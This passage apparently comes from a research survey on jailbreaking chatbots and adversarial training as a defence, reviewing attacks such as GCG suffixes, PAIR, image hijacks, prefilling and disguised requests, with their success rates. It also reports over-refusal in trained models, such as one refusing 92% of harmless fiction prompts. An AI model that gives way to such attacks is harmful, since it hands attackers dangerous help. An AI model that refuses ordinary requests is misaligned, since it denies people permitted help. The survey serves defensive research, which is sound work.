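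- The search is cheap enough to repeat for every picture at every step of training. Seven to ten attack steps multiply the cost by eight or nine, which is tolerable for a small classifier.
- The network has capacity to spare, there is plenty of training data, and the user can accept more mistakes on ordinary inputs.
- Outsiders can attack the finished model with full knowledge of it. Mądry and colleagues published their code and invited others to break their networks, and years of such attempts are the main reason to trust the figures.

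## What changes when the input is language?

Adversarial training needs an attack to train against and a right answer to teach. For image classifiers, Mądry and colleagues put both into one short formula, in which the attacker searches a small box around each picture for the change with the highest loss. The nearest equivalent for jailbreaks is

$$\max_{x \in X} H\big(f(x)\big)$$

where $f(x)$ is the chatbot's answer to the input $x$, $X$ is the set of inputs the attacker may use, and $H$ measures how harmful the answer is. This looks simpler than the formula for images. But researchers have no agreed definition of $X$ or $H$, and the maximum would be very hard to find even if they had.

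### Which texts are close together?

In the image test, every picture in the box is supposed to deserve the same label as the original. With text, a small change can call for a different answer. "How do I kill a Python process?" is about stopping a program, but without the last word it is about killing a snake. Translating the question into French changes nearly every word but not the right answer. A rule that let the attacker change, say, three words would include texts that need different answers and exclude almost every jailbreak described so far.

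Attackers have little reason to keep to such a rule anyway. Researchers limited changes to pixels because they wanted the altered pictures to look normal to a person. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) points out that no person checks what users type into a chatbot, so a jailbreak needn't look innocent. It only has to fit into the model's input, which is so long that its length hardly limits anyone. The paper suggests limiting the attacker's computation instead, measured by how many times the attacker may run the model. That makes tests easier to compare, but it doesn't help a trainer decide which texts to cover.

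Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trace the difficulty to the purpose of the attack. An attacker trying to make an image classifier mislabel a cat has to leave the cat recognisable, because swapping in a photograph of a dog wouldn't fool the classifier. By contrast, a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the input, so any text may count as an attack. But a user who pastes in a harmful text and asks the chatbot to repeat it gets a harmful answer without learning anything new, and researchers have no common standard for excluding such inputs.

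Prompt injection is closer to the image problem in one respect, because a trainer can often get the right answer by running the model on the same material without the attacker's text. But that text can have any wording and almost any length, so the possible changes to the input aren't limited to a small range here either.

### Searching among words

Suppose researchers settled on a set of inputs, such as a fixed request followed by 20 tokens of the attacker's choice. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $(10^5)^{20} = 10^{100}$ such strings, far too many to try. But the number alone can't be the difficulty, because images allow far more. Under the usual limit of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a small colour picture can take up to 17 levels, which gives roughly $17^{3072} \approx 10^{3780}$ altered pictures, and projected gradient descent still seems to get close to the worst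 of them in a few steps.

It can do this because a pixel value can change by a tiny amount, and the gradient predicts the effect of tiny changes well. Tokens don't have tiny steps between them. The network begins by looking up an *embedding* for each token, a list of numbers that represents the token inside the network. The gradient shows how the loss would respond if those numbers shifted slightly, but the shifted list usually belongs to no token, and an attacker can only type tokens. The nearest real token may be so far away that the gradient is no longer a reliable guide. (Pixel values are whole numbers too, but their levels are so close together that rounding does little harm.)

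In June 2023 it was unclear whether this made chatbots safe from automatic attacks. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tried two existing text attacks on Vicuna, a small open chatbot with some fine-tuning against toxic output. Even when the attacks could choose 30 tokens freely, the better one succeeded in only 8% of cases.

To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were poor, the researchers tested the attacks on puzzles with known solutions. By brute force, they found short strings that made GPT-2, an older model, produce a very unlikely next token. They then ran the attacks to see if they could find any string with the same effect. The better attack solved 11% of the puzzles, and 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Its failure against Vicuna was therefore weak evidence that Vicuna was robust. The researchers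 also attacked four open models that accept pictures, using projected gradient descent on the pixels, and got toxic text out of them every time. They conjectured that a better text attack would work just as well.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a program that searches for a string, usually gibberish, that makes a model likely to begin its answer by agreeing to a request. One string, optimised on 25 harmful requests, worked on 98 of 100 new requests to Vicuna, and another worked on 84 of the same 100 with Llama 2 7B.

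The strings also worked on commercial chatbots whose weights the researchers did not have. The researchers optimised several strings on two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and tried them with 388 requests.

| Chatbot | Request alone | Best single short string | At least one string worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
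| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The figures for Google's PaLM 2 are on the high side, because the researchers looked at eight answers each time and counted the attack as a success if any was harmful. They think the strings may have worked so well on OpenAI's models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) found that adversarial strings transferred much less consistently among 13 open models. Models trained on preferences between answers were extremely hard to jailbreak this way, even with strings optimised directly on them. This is hard to reconcile with the 84% on Llama 2, whose chat version was also trained on people's preferences. Models safety-trained only by fine-tuning on examples often refused plain requests but were highly susceptible to the strings. I wouldn't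 expect either paper's rates to hold for a model it didn't test.

The search also takes a lot of computation. Jain and colleagues put Zou and colleagues' attack at 513,000 model evaluations, spread over two models, whereas one to five gradient computations can be enough to attack an image classifier. An attacker can run the search once and reuse the string, but a trainer has to repeat it because adversarial training needs new attacks as the network changes. Preparing one such string for each of 1,000 training examples would take about half a billion evaluations, and further training might soon make the strings useless.

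Optimised strings have a weakness that altered pictures lack, which is that they look like gibberish. Jain and colleagues measured this by *perplexity*, which is high when a language model finds a text improbable. For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\log \mathrm{ppl} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

A filter based on perplexity caught nearly all the strings. When the researchers made the search look for strings that were both effective and natural, its success rate soon fell below that of the plain requests. They would have expected an attack on images to meet both conditions easily. (The filter also rejected 6 to 9% of ordinary requests on average, depending on the version, which is too many for a chatbot to turn away.)

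Rando and colleagues still describe automatic search over text as extremely inefficient and close to random search, and say that human experts often find stronger attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) lists Zou and colleagues' 2023 method among the most used attacks. It also tests an attack that doesn't use gradients and instead tries up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each request.

Adversarial training with a weak text search has the same problem as training with one-step attacks on images. Mądry and colleagues had evidence that their image search came close to the worst case, but there is no similar evidence for text attacks. A model that withstands every string its trainers found may therefore still fail against a better search.

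### Who decides whether an attack worked?

A program can check whether an image classifier chose the right label, but evaluating $H$ requires a judge. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares the labels of six automatic judges with those of three experts. The experts reached 95% agreement, and GPT-4, the best of the six judges, reached 88%.

Other judges do much worse. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested judges on 596 answers that people had labelled. He measured precision, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful answers that the judge flags. Together they determine how far a judge distorts the count:

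$$\frac{\text{reported successes}}{\text{real successes}} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

A classifier built for the purpose had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it would count about 117 successes for every 100 real ones. Three chat models used as judges had precisions between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. The one with the lowest recall would count six or seven successes for the same 100.

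The choice of judge can also change which model looks safest. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) tested each of seven small open models on 250 harmful prompts, most of them disguised. It scored the answers once with a list of refusal phrases and once with a language model, which could rate an answer as harmful or partly harmful.

| Model | Success by phrase list | By language model, harmful or partly harmful | By language model, harmful only |
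|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.8% | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.6% | 62.0% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.6% | 30.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.4% | 29.2% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18.4% | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.8% | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 11.2% | 20.0% | 2.8% |

Llama 3.1 is the most vulnerable model when judged by the phrase list and the second most robust when judged by the language model. Much of the difference comes from apostrophes. The phrase list contained only straight ones, and Llama 3.1 often used curly ones, so at least 49 of the 102 answers counted as successful attacks were refusals. The language model's judgments may also be wrong. The judge was Phi-4, one of the seven models tested, so it also scored its own answers. The researchers have not yet checked its scores against human labels, and a preliminary look by a non-expert found much lower rates of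 harm.

Attacks can make judging harder by distorting the answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that four well-known automatic judges did only slightly better than chance, on average, on answers that people had labelled. This test was harder than judging every answer would be, because people labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the easy refusals. But flagged answers are the ones that count towards an attack success rate.

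A judge's false alarms inflate success rates most for attacks that make many tries. Even if a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 100 as harmful, an attacker who makes hundreds of tries will probably score a "success" without getting a single harmful answer.

These errors affect training as well as testing. If an automatic judge picks out the successful attacks used for training, the model learns from the judge's mistakes. Rando and colleagues also warn that a defence containing a filter similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score and still miss whatever the judge misses. Prompt injection is often easier to score, because a test can check whether the assistant took a specific action, such as sending an email.

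### Attackers who answer back

So far the attacker has chosen one text and sent it. A person trying to persuade a chatbot reads each answer before writing the next message. If $x_k$ is the attacker's message in turn $k$ and $y_k$ the chatbot's answer, then

$$x_{k+1} = s(x_1, y_1, \dots, x_k, y_k)$$

where $s$ is the attacker's strategy. To train against the worst case, a developer would have to search through strategies, each of which can lead to many different conversations. The gradient is little help here, because the chatbot draws its answers token by token at random and the attacker reacts to what it drew.

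People can write successful attacks with very little effort. When the strings that Zou and colleagues had optimised failed on some requests to GPT-3.5, one of them reworded the readable part of each prompt, spending at most 30 seconds on each request. Nearly all the rewritten prompts worked. Rando and colleagues note that many successful attacks rely on personas, long conversations or social pressure, which are hard to express as a quantity for a program to maximise. Training on optimised gibberish may therefore do little to prepare a model for attacks that rely on persuasion.

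An attacker can also split a harmful request into questions that are each harmless on their own. A trainer then can't easily say which answer was wrong. A chatbot that answers all such questions may give the attacker everything needed, but refusing them all will also turn away students and hobbyists.

When an injection targets an agent, the person who planted the text usually can't take part in the conversation. But the agent may call its tools many times, and researchers often can't see the intermediate results they would need to improve an attack. Rando and colleagues write that most injections are still handmade and that defences are trained mainly on known ones.

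### Chatbots that accept pictures

Chatbots that accept pictures let researchers study discreteness separately from the other problems. In a typical design, one network turns the picture into a series of embeddings, and the language model processes them together with the embeddings of the text. The attacker can again make tiny changes to the picture by following the gradient, while the language model and its safety training stay the same.

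In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024) attacked one such model, LLaVA, through both pictures and text. They could change each value in a picture by at most 8/255. For text, they used Zou and colleagues' method with 32 free tokens, the number of tokens LLaVA makes from a picture.

| Attacker's goal | Altered picture | Optimised text |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model output an exact sentence | 99% | 13.5% |
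| Make it copy the user's text into an email command | 73% | 0% |
| Make it answer a harmful request | 92% | 82% |

The picture worked far better than text for the two goals that required exact output, but only slightly better for jailbreaks, where any helpful answer counts. On this model at least, the discreteness of text made precise control difficult but gave little protection against jailbreaks.

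These attackers had the model's weights. An attacker without them has to prepare the picture using another model and hope it also works on the target, as it often does between image classifiers. Bailey and colleagues tried this on two models without success.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tried the same on more than 40 open models. An optimised picture always jailbroke the model it was made for, in fewer than 500 gradient steps, whether or not the language model had safety training. It did not work on unrelated models, even those built on the same language model or image-processing network. Pictures optimised on eight models at once jailbroke all eight but failed on every other model.

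The researchers found some transfer, but only between closely related models. When two models had the same starting point and one had some additional training data, a picture made to attack the first raised the second's score for harmful help from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first model. Attacking eight closely related models together brought most target models close to the maximum score.

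The researchers don't claim that transferable pictures are impossible, and they can't fully explain why text strings transfer better. A picture became less effective as the model it was made for was trained further, so its effect may depend on details that differ between training runs. For a company that keeps its weights secret, the result is more reassuring than Carlini and colleagues' 100% success rate. Releasing a model's weights lets attackers optimise pictures on it.

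### Adversarial training on text before ChatGPT

Researchers had adapted adversarial training to language years before anyone was jailbreaking chatbots. In 2016, Takeru Miyato and colleagues used it to train text classifiers, for tasks such as telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. They avoided the problem of discrete words by changing the embeddings:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, E(x)+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

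Here $E(x)$ is the embeddings of the text $x$, and the attacker may shift them by a total distance of at most $\epsilon$. This restores the small region around each example and the useful gradient. But the shifted embeddings usually match no real words, so no user could type the attack.

That mattered little, because the main purpose was to improve accuracy on ordinary text. A network that has to give the same answer for slightly shifted embeddings is less likely to rely on chance patterns in its training data. FreeLB, a method from 2019, applied the idea to larger language models, and Jain and colleagues note that it also aimed to improve performance, not robustness. For image classifiers, by contrast, adversarial training usually reduces accuracy. Researchers have since returned to embeddings to protect chatbots, but this raises the question of whether training on inputs that no user could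 type helps a chatbot resist attacks written in real text.

### A harder problem, or a more realistic one?

Rando and colleagues conclude that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than attacks on image classifiers. They consider this a bad sign because a decade of work has not solved even the problem of small changes to images. The 2026 conference version of their paper is titled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

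They argue that other researchers may be unable to repeat a test because companies change their chatbots without notice. It is also harder to measure how much a defence reduces a chatbot's usefulness, which matters because a chatbot that refuses everything is safe but useless. An image classifier can be scored by its accuracy on ordinary pictures, but people use chatbots for too many purposes for a single number to cover. Developers also cannot rely on a guarantee like randomised smoothing, which requires a limit on how much the attacker changes the input.

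They accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but say this isn't progress in the worst case, because most models still give harmful answers under some attack. For scientific work, they recommend narrower problems with clear rules, like the earlier limit on pixel changes. That is good advice for measuring progress, but a developer can reduce the number of successful attacks without a formal definition of harm. Whether this is enough depends on how much damage one successful attack can do.

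The paper also discusses several replies. One is that the problems look harder because researchers have moved from toy problems to real security. Another is that jailbreaks may be easier to stop than adversarial pictures, because the chatbot only has to avoid certain answers rather than find the one right label. Rando and colleagues object that a chatbot can reveal the same dangerous knowledge in many forms, including answers to harmless-looking questions.

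Unlike an image classifier, a chatbot can also work out in words what a user is asking for and compare that with a written rule. A chatbot that has learned to refuse help with a weapon might recognise the same request in a story, in code or in another language, even if its training covered none of these forms, whereas a classifier trained on small pixel changes learns nothing about stickers or odd camera angles. If so, adversarial training could work even with examples far from the worst case, because each one would teach the model something about a whole class of requests.

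Reasoning can fail too. The forged reasoning that Ye and colleagues planted in prompts worked because models treated it as their own, and a model that reasons about each message separately may miss a harmful plan spread over ten of them. If the argument is right, a model trained on some kinds of attack should also resist kinds left out of its training, and researchers can test this.

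## Does adversarial training make chatbots harder to jailbreak?

Adversarial training has made small language models much harder to jailbreak with the kinds of attack used in training, and usually somewhat harder with other kinds. The experiments differ mainly in their training attacks, which include failures found by people, strings optimised by a program, changes to the numbers inside the network, and prompts written by another model. Nobody can search all possible texts for the worst one, so the most informative result in each experiment is how well the model resists attacks it never trained on.

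### Failures that people found

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues studied a simpler task than a chatbot's. Their system read three sentences of a story and added a fourth, in which no character was supposed to be injured. A language model wrote candidate sentences, and a separate classifier with 304 million weights rejected those that seemed to involve an injury. The researchers attacked and trained only the classifier, so the experiment is closer to hardening a safeguard classifier than to hardening a chatbot.

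The researchers hired contractors to write passages in which someone gets hurt but which the classifier scored as safe. The contractors produced 1,492 training examples, and GPT-3 paraphrased some of these into another 12,514. The contractors then wrote 4,904 more with a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements. The researchers trained each classifier on 166,210 examples, so any improvement had to come from the kind of examples, not their number.

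They measured how long a contractor needed, on average, to find a new failure.

| Contractors worked | Original classifier | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Training roughly doubled the time either way, and the classifier did no worse on ordinary stories, where it still missed only 2 of 2,447 injuries. But contractors with the tool needed 26 minutes to fool the trained classifier, not much more than the 20 minutes they had needed to fool the original one by hand. A better attack therefore cancelled most of the gain. (The 44 minutes is also a rough figure, with a 95% confidence interval from 31 to 67.)

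The remaining failures tended to be milder and implied injuries more often than they described them, though this is based on one researcher's ratings of ten examples per classifier. When the researchers attacked the classifier themselves, using different tricks than the contractors had, they still found passages with direct injuries. Passages that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, so most of these weaknesses were there from the start.

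The system could also be very cautious, because the story model wrote another sentence whenever the classifier rejected one. The classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, yet readers noticed hardly any loss of quality. But a chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be close to useless.

In 2023, Jain and colleagues tried training a chat model on prompts that people had written to attack an earlier model, because generating optimised attack strings during training would have taken too much compute. These prompts made up a fifth of the training data, and each was paired with a refusal.

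This barely helped against optimised strings, which worked on 96% of requests to the original model, 96% after training that included the added prompts from the beginning, and 95% when the researchers added the prompts in a later round of training. But the two trained models answered 94% and 89% of harmful requests, respectively, even without an attack. They had hardly learned to refuse, so the experiment is a poor test of whether refusals learned from one kind of attack carry over to another.

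Stronger versions made the model unusable. Training on harmful prompts alone soon made it refuse everything. When the researchers also trained it to make the harmful answers less likely, it replied to most instructions by repeating words such as "cannot", and with a smaller share of harmful prompts it repeated a single token. Later methods therefore include a way to preserve the model's ordinary behaviour, usually by also training on harmless conversations.

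### Searching for text during training

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found a way to train on optimised strings. Finding one string with GCG, Zou and colleagues' search method, took about 20 minutes on a fast graphics processor. To avoid starting each search from scratch, Mazeika's team kept their attacks from one training step to the next, an idea they borrowed from faster training methods for image classifiers.

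Their method, R2D2, keeps a pool of 180 strings. At each training step it picks eight of them, improves each with five steps of search against the current model, and then adjusts the model. Every 50 steps it discards a fifth of the pool and starts new strings, for variety. For an attack $x$, the model's weights change so as to reduce

$$-\log\big(1-p(\text{harmful opening}\mid x)\big)\;-\;\log p(\text{refusal}\mid x)\;+\;L_{\text{ordinary}}$$

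The first term is large when the model is likely to begin the harmful answer, and the second is large when it is unlikely to refuse. The last term is the usual training loss on harmless conversations. A new search for eight strings at each of the 500 training steps would have taken about 1,300 processor hours, while the whole R2D2 run took 128 (16 hours on eight processors).

GCG succeeded against the resulting 7-billion-weight model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B. The R2D2 model also resisted every attack tested better than Zephyr 7B, a similar model trained without R2D2, so the training carried over to other attacks to some extent. But it gained less against attacks that looked less like GCG, such as PAIR, in which another language model reads the chatbot's answers and keeps rewriting the prompt in ordinary English. Averaged over all attacks,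 the R2D2 model came third, behind the two Llama 2 models, so Meta's ordinary safety training gave broader protection than adversarial training that used one strong attack.

The R2D2 model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation and general knowledge, while a comparable model scored 6.5. Mazeika and colleagues took this as evidence that the method largely preserves usefulness, but later tests cast doubt on that.

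The same kind of search can train a defence without changing the model's weights. Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, searched for a 15-token "guard prefix" that the developer puts in front of every user message. They alternated between improving an attack string and improving the prefix. The prefix cut the average success rate of five attacks from 70.8% to 1.8% on Vicuna 7B, and from 32.6% to 0.8% on Llama 2 7B. A hand-written safety reminder did almost as well on Llama 2, at 1.4%, but had no effect on Vicuna. The researchers assumed that attackers don't know the defence, so these figures don't show how well it would work against someone who had worked out the prefix.

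### Attacking the embeddings instead

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, gave up searching for text and attacked the embeddings, as Miyato and colleagues had done with text classifiers. For a harmful request $x$, the attacker has a particular harmful answer $\hat y$ in mind and looks for the shift $\delta^*$ that makes it most likely:

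$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le \epsilon}\; \log p_\theta\big(\hat y \mid E(x)+\delta\big)$$

Here $E(x)$ stands for the embeddings of the request and $\delta_i$ for the shift in the embedding of its $i$-th token. The trainer then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to get a safe answer $y$ in spite of the shift:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta^{*}) + \log p_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta^{*})\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(v\mid u)\big]$$

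The last term covers harmless requests $u$ with helpful answers $v$. One step of training goes as follows:

1. Take a harmful request, such as one of 20 tokens, and look up its embeddings. In Llama 2 7B each embedding has 4,096 numbers, so the attacker can adjust 81,920 numbers in all.
2. Run the network and compute the gradient of the harmful answer's log-probability with respect to those numbers.
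3. Move the embeddings a little in the direction that makes the harmful answer more likely. If a token's total shift exceeds the limit, scale it back. For Llama 2 the limit was 5% of the typical size of an embedding.
4. Repeat the last two steps until there have been ten in all.
5. Run the network on the shifted embeddings and adjust the weights, so that the refusal becomes more likely and the harmful answer less likely.
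6. Adjust the weights on a harmless request too, with no shift, so that the model goes on answering it.

Most of this comes from Mądry and colleagues' method for images, including the small region around each example and the multi-step search within it. The right answer is even easier to supply than for images, because Xhonneux and colleagues used the same one-sentence refusal for every harmful request. This attack tries to produce a specific answer, whereas the image attack only has to produce any wrong label.

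The method takes little compute because the gradient shows directly how to change the embeddings. As with images, each attack step takes two passes through the network, so ten steps take 20. A step of text search also computes a gradient, but it then has to run the network on hundreds of candidate strings to find the best one. With 512 candidates, the number in Mo and colleagues' search, the five steps of R2D2 would take 2,570 passes. That is 128.5 times as many, the ratio Xhonneux and colleagues report for a single attack. They estimate that R2D2's entire training takes 299 times as much compute as their own.

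They trained five models with 2 to 7 billion weights this way and tested them with GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, a program that evolves readable jailbreaks by mutation. None of these attacks were used in training. The attacks succeeded much less often, and in the best cases every attempt failed. Training on shifts that no user could type can therefore protect a model against typed attacks. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation that treats the problem as learning from examples in the model's input. Each test used only 40 harmful requests, though, because text attacks are slow to run. Even if all 40 attacks fail, the true success rate could still be about 7%.

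Xhonneux and colleagues also found a flaw in the earlier testing. Researchers had tested safety with the marker tokens that surround a user's message in a real chat, but had run most tests of usefulness without them. With the markers in place, the R2D2 model often refused harmless requests. Xhonneux's team checked this with 40 harmless commands, such as a request for a story, written in the same grammatical form as HarmBench's harmful ones. They concluded that R2D2 training had partly taught the model to refuse that form of sentence. Their own models refused far fewer of the commands.

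### Deeper layers

An embedding is only the network's input, which the network then transforms in dozens of successive layers. Stephen Casper and colleagues trained models against attacks that alter the numbers in those inner layers, a method called *latent adversarial training*. Their attacks were designed only to push the model away from the right answer. Casper later worked on a version whose attacks steer the model towards a specific harmful answer. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested this version on jailbreaks.

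The idea rests on the hypothesis, suggested by several lines of research, that ordinary safety training mostly suppresses a harmful ability without removing it from the network. The inner layers represent text more abstractly than the embeddings do, so one shift in those layers might correspond to many differently worded prompts. Training against such shifts might then affect the ability itself.

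The researchers shifted the numbers at four layers spread through the network, and only at the tokens of the request. In their main jailbreak experiments, they also attacked the embeddings. The table shows attack success rates for Llama 3 8B, where "refusal training" means ordinary fine-tuning on pairs of refusals and harmful answers. Prefilling supplies the first words of the harmful answer, and the many-shot attack combines GCG with a long series of example exchanges.

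| Test | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

Ordinary refusal training accounts for much of the improvement, but unlike the adversarial version, it left the model more vulnerable to PAIR. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only slightly, from 63.8% to 61.3%. The experiment can't show how much the deeper attacks contributed on this model, because the researchers didn't train a Llama 3 with embedding attacks alone. The attack success rates may also be too high, since the researchers estimate that most of the successes the automatic judge counted in some tests may have been false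 alarms. Still, they managed to jailbreak the model by hand, though they found it fairly difficult.

In the study, the combined method used over 700 times less computation than R2D2 on Llama 2, measured in passes through the network. It used only about 36 times fewer processor hours, probably because a computer can run many of the passes in a text search at once. That saving was still enough to let the method run on a single graphics processor in less than half a day.

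Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Beyond the Support*, put the defence itself in the chatbot's inner layers. They left the weights unchanged and trained a small extra network to correct the activations, the numbers computed in those layers, while the chatbot answers. The corrections push a jailbroken chatbot back towards refusing and are meant not to affect its answers to harmless requests.

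They used adversarial training because AlphaSteer, an earlier defence of this kind that learns from examples of known jailbreaks, failed. They trained AlphaSteer for Mistral 7B on some families of attack and tested it on six. The scores, from 0 to 100, reflect how specific and convincing the harmful answers were.

| Families used in training | Highest score on these | Average score on the others |
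|---|---|---|
| GCG | 8.8 | 32.3 |
| GCG and AutoDAN | 8.1 | 29.2 |
| GCG, AutoDAN and GPTFuzz | 8.4 | 29.6 |
| All six | 8.2 | none left |

Each family of attacks became much less effective once it was in the training set, but families that were left out stayed about as effective as before, so a developer who trains this way has to know every attack in advance.

Chen and colleagues therefore trained without any jailbreak prompts. They took the activations $h_r$ that a refused request produces and looked for directions $v$ in which a shift of size $R$ makes the model comply:

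$$h_{\text{adv}} = h_r + R\,v$$

Of 128 such directions, an average of 62 made Llama 3 8B answer a given harmful request. The inner step of training searches for varied directions that the current defence handles badly, and the outer step improves the defence against them. After this training, the same six families of attack had success rates mostly below 5% on three models. None of those attacks had appeared in training, so this is stronger evidence of generalisation than low success rates for attacks that had. But all six are well known, and a jailbreak that alters the activations in a way the search never tried could still succeed.

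### Mixing attacks

In 2025, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues introduced MixAT, which adds some text attacks to the embedding attacks. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT as better than embedding training alone, with a similar running time.

The same paper describes a result by Fu and colleagues (2025), who found, in theory and in experiments, that training on attack strings of one length protects a model against strings that are quadratically longer. Doubling the length used in training should therefore roughly quadruple the length that the model withstands. This would greatly reduce the computation needed for training, because short strings take less computation to find. But the result concerns longer attacks of the same kind, and an attacker can also choose another kind, such as a DAN prompt instead of a string of gibberish.

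### Attacks that a model invents

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, trained a second language model to write the attacks. Most automatic attackers start from known jailbreaks or templates. The CHASE attacker got none and had to find out by reinforcement learning which rewordings of a harmful request work. Its reward for a prompt was

$$R = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c}{2}\;\times\; I$$

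where $r$ is 1 if the chatbot refuses and 0 otherwise, $s$ and $c$ say how specific and convincing the answer is, and $I$ says how well it fulfils the original request. Because the two parts are multiplied, the attacker gets nothing for a refusal, and nothing for a harmless question that the chatbot happily answers. With a sum, it could have earned a reward by dropping the harmful part of the request. The attacker ended up inventing characters, fictional scenes, hypothetical cases and academic settings, which are much the same disguises that people had used since 2022.

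The defending chatbot was Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers collected about 800 prompts that had jailbroken it and used reinforcement learning to reward it for refusing them, with a higher reward for a well-explained refusal. This worked poorly by itself, raising the refusal rate on these prompts from 0% to 48%, because reinforcement learning needs both good and bad answers to the same prompt and the chatbot nearly always complied. The researchers then sampled many answers to each prompt, kept the best refusals, had another model write refusals for prompts that had none, and fine-tuned the chatbot on the result. Half of the examples in this last stage were harmless, to prevent over-refusal.

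They also repeated the procedure with prompts from PAIR instead of the CHASE attacker. Only the source of the attacks differed, so this is an unusually clean test of the effect of training on a wider range of attacks. The table shows the average score on two sets of harmful requests. The score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both how often the model complies and how specific and convincing its answers are. TAP is a more elaborate attack related to PAIR, and PAP uses persuasion techniques from psychology.

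| Attack in the test | Original model | Trained on PAIR | Trained on CHASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| TAP | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| AutoDAN | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| PAP | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Translation into rare languages | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

The researchers compare average scores across all five attacks, which fell by 29% with PAIR training and 43% with CHASE training. That understates the difference, because one of the models had been trained on PAIR, which is among the five. Across the other four attacks, the average score fell by only 9% with PAIR training and by 51% with CHASE training. Variety in the training attacks evidently matters a great deal, at least for this model.

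The CHASE model still did badly against PAIR, an attack that revises its prompt after each refusal. On one of the two sets of requests, the model refused only 11% of PAIR's prompts, the same share as before training, although its answers became less useful to an attacker. But PAIR prompts prepared in advance for other models never worked on it. Testing with a fixed list of attacks can therefore make a model look far safer than it is against an attacker who adapts to its answers.

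The paper presents this as the first demonstration of its kind, partly on the grounds that R2D2 and the embedding methods were tested only on the attacks they had trained on. This is too harsh on the earlier work, since Mazeika and colleagues tested R2D2 on many other attacks, and Xhonneux and colleagues tested the embedding methods entirely on text. The comparison between the two sources of training prompts is still new evidence, though it comes from one small model and language models did all the scoring.

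### Has the model learned what harm is?

CHASE training lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10, which is a serious drop for a chatbot that people use for general questions. Most of the loss was in mathematics, science and the humanities, and coding scores fell only a little.

The model refused none of 100 ordinary instructions, but it refused far more often on XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

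| Harmless prompts in XSTest | Answered |
|---|---|
| Privacy of public figures | 96% |
| Definitions | 76% |
| Historical events | 68% |
| Words with two meanings | 44% |
| Harmless targets | 28% |
| Figurative language | 24% |
| Privacy of fictional characters | 16% |
| Games and fiction | 8% |
| All 250 prompts | 44% |

The model correctly refused 99% of the genuinely unsafe prompts in the same collection. For questions about public figures it distinguishes harmless from harmful very well. For games and fiction it hardly distinguishes them at all, since it refuses 92% of the harmless prompts too. (There are only 25 prompts of each kind, and all of them are meant to look suspicious, so the model would answer a larger share of everyday questions about games.)

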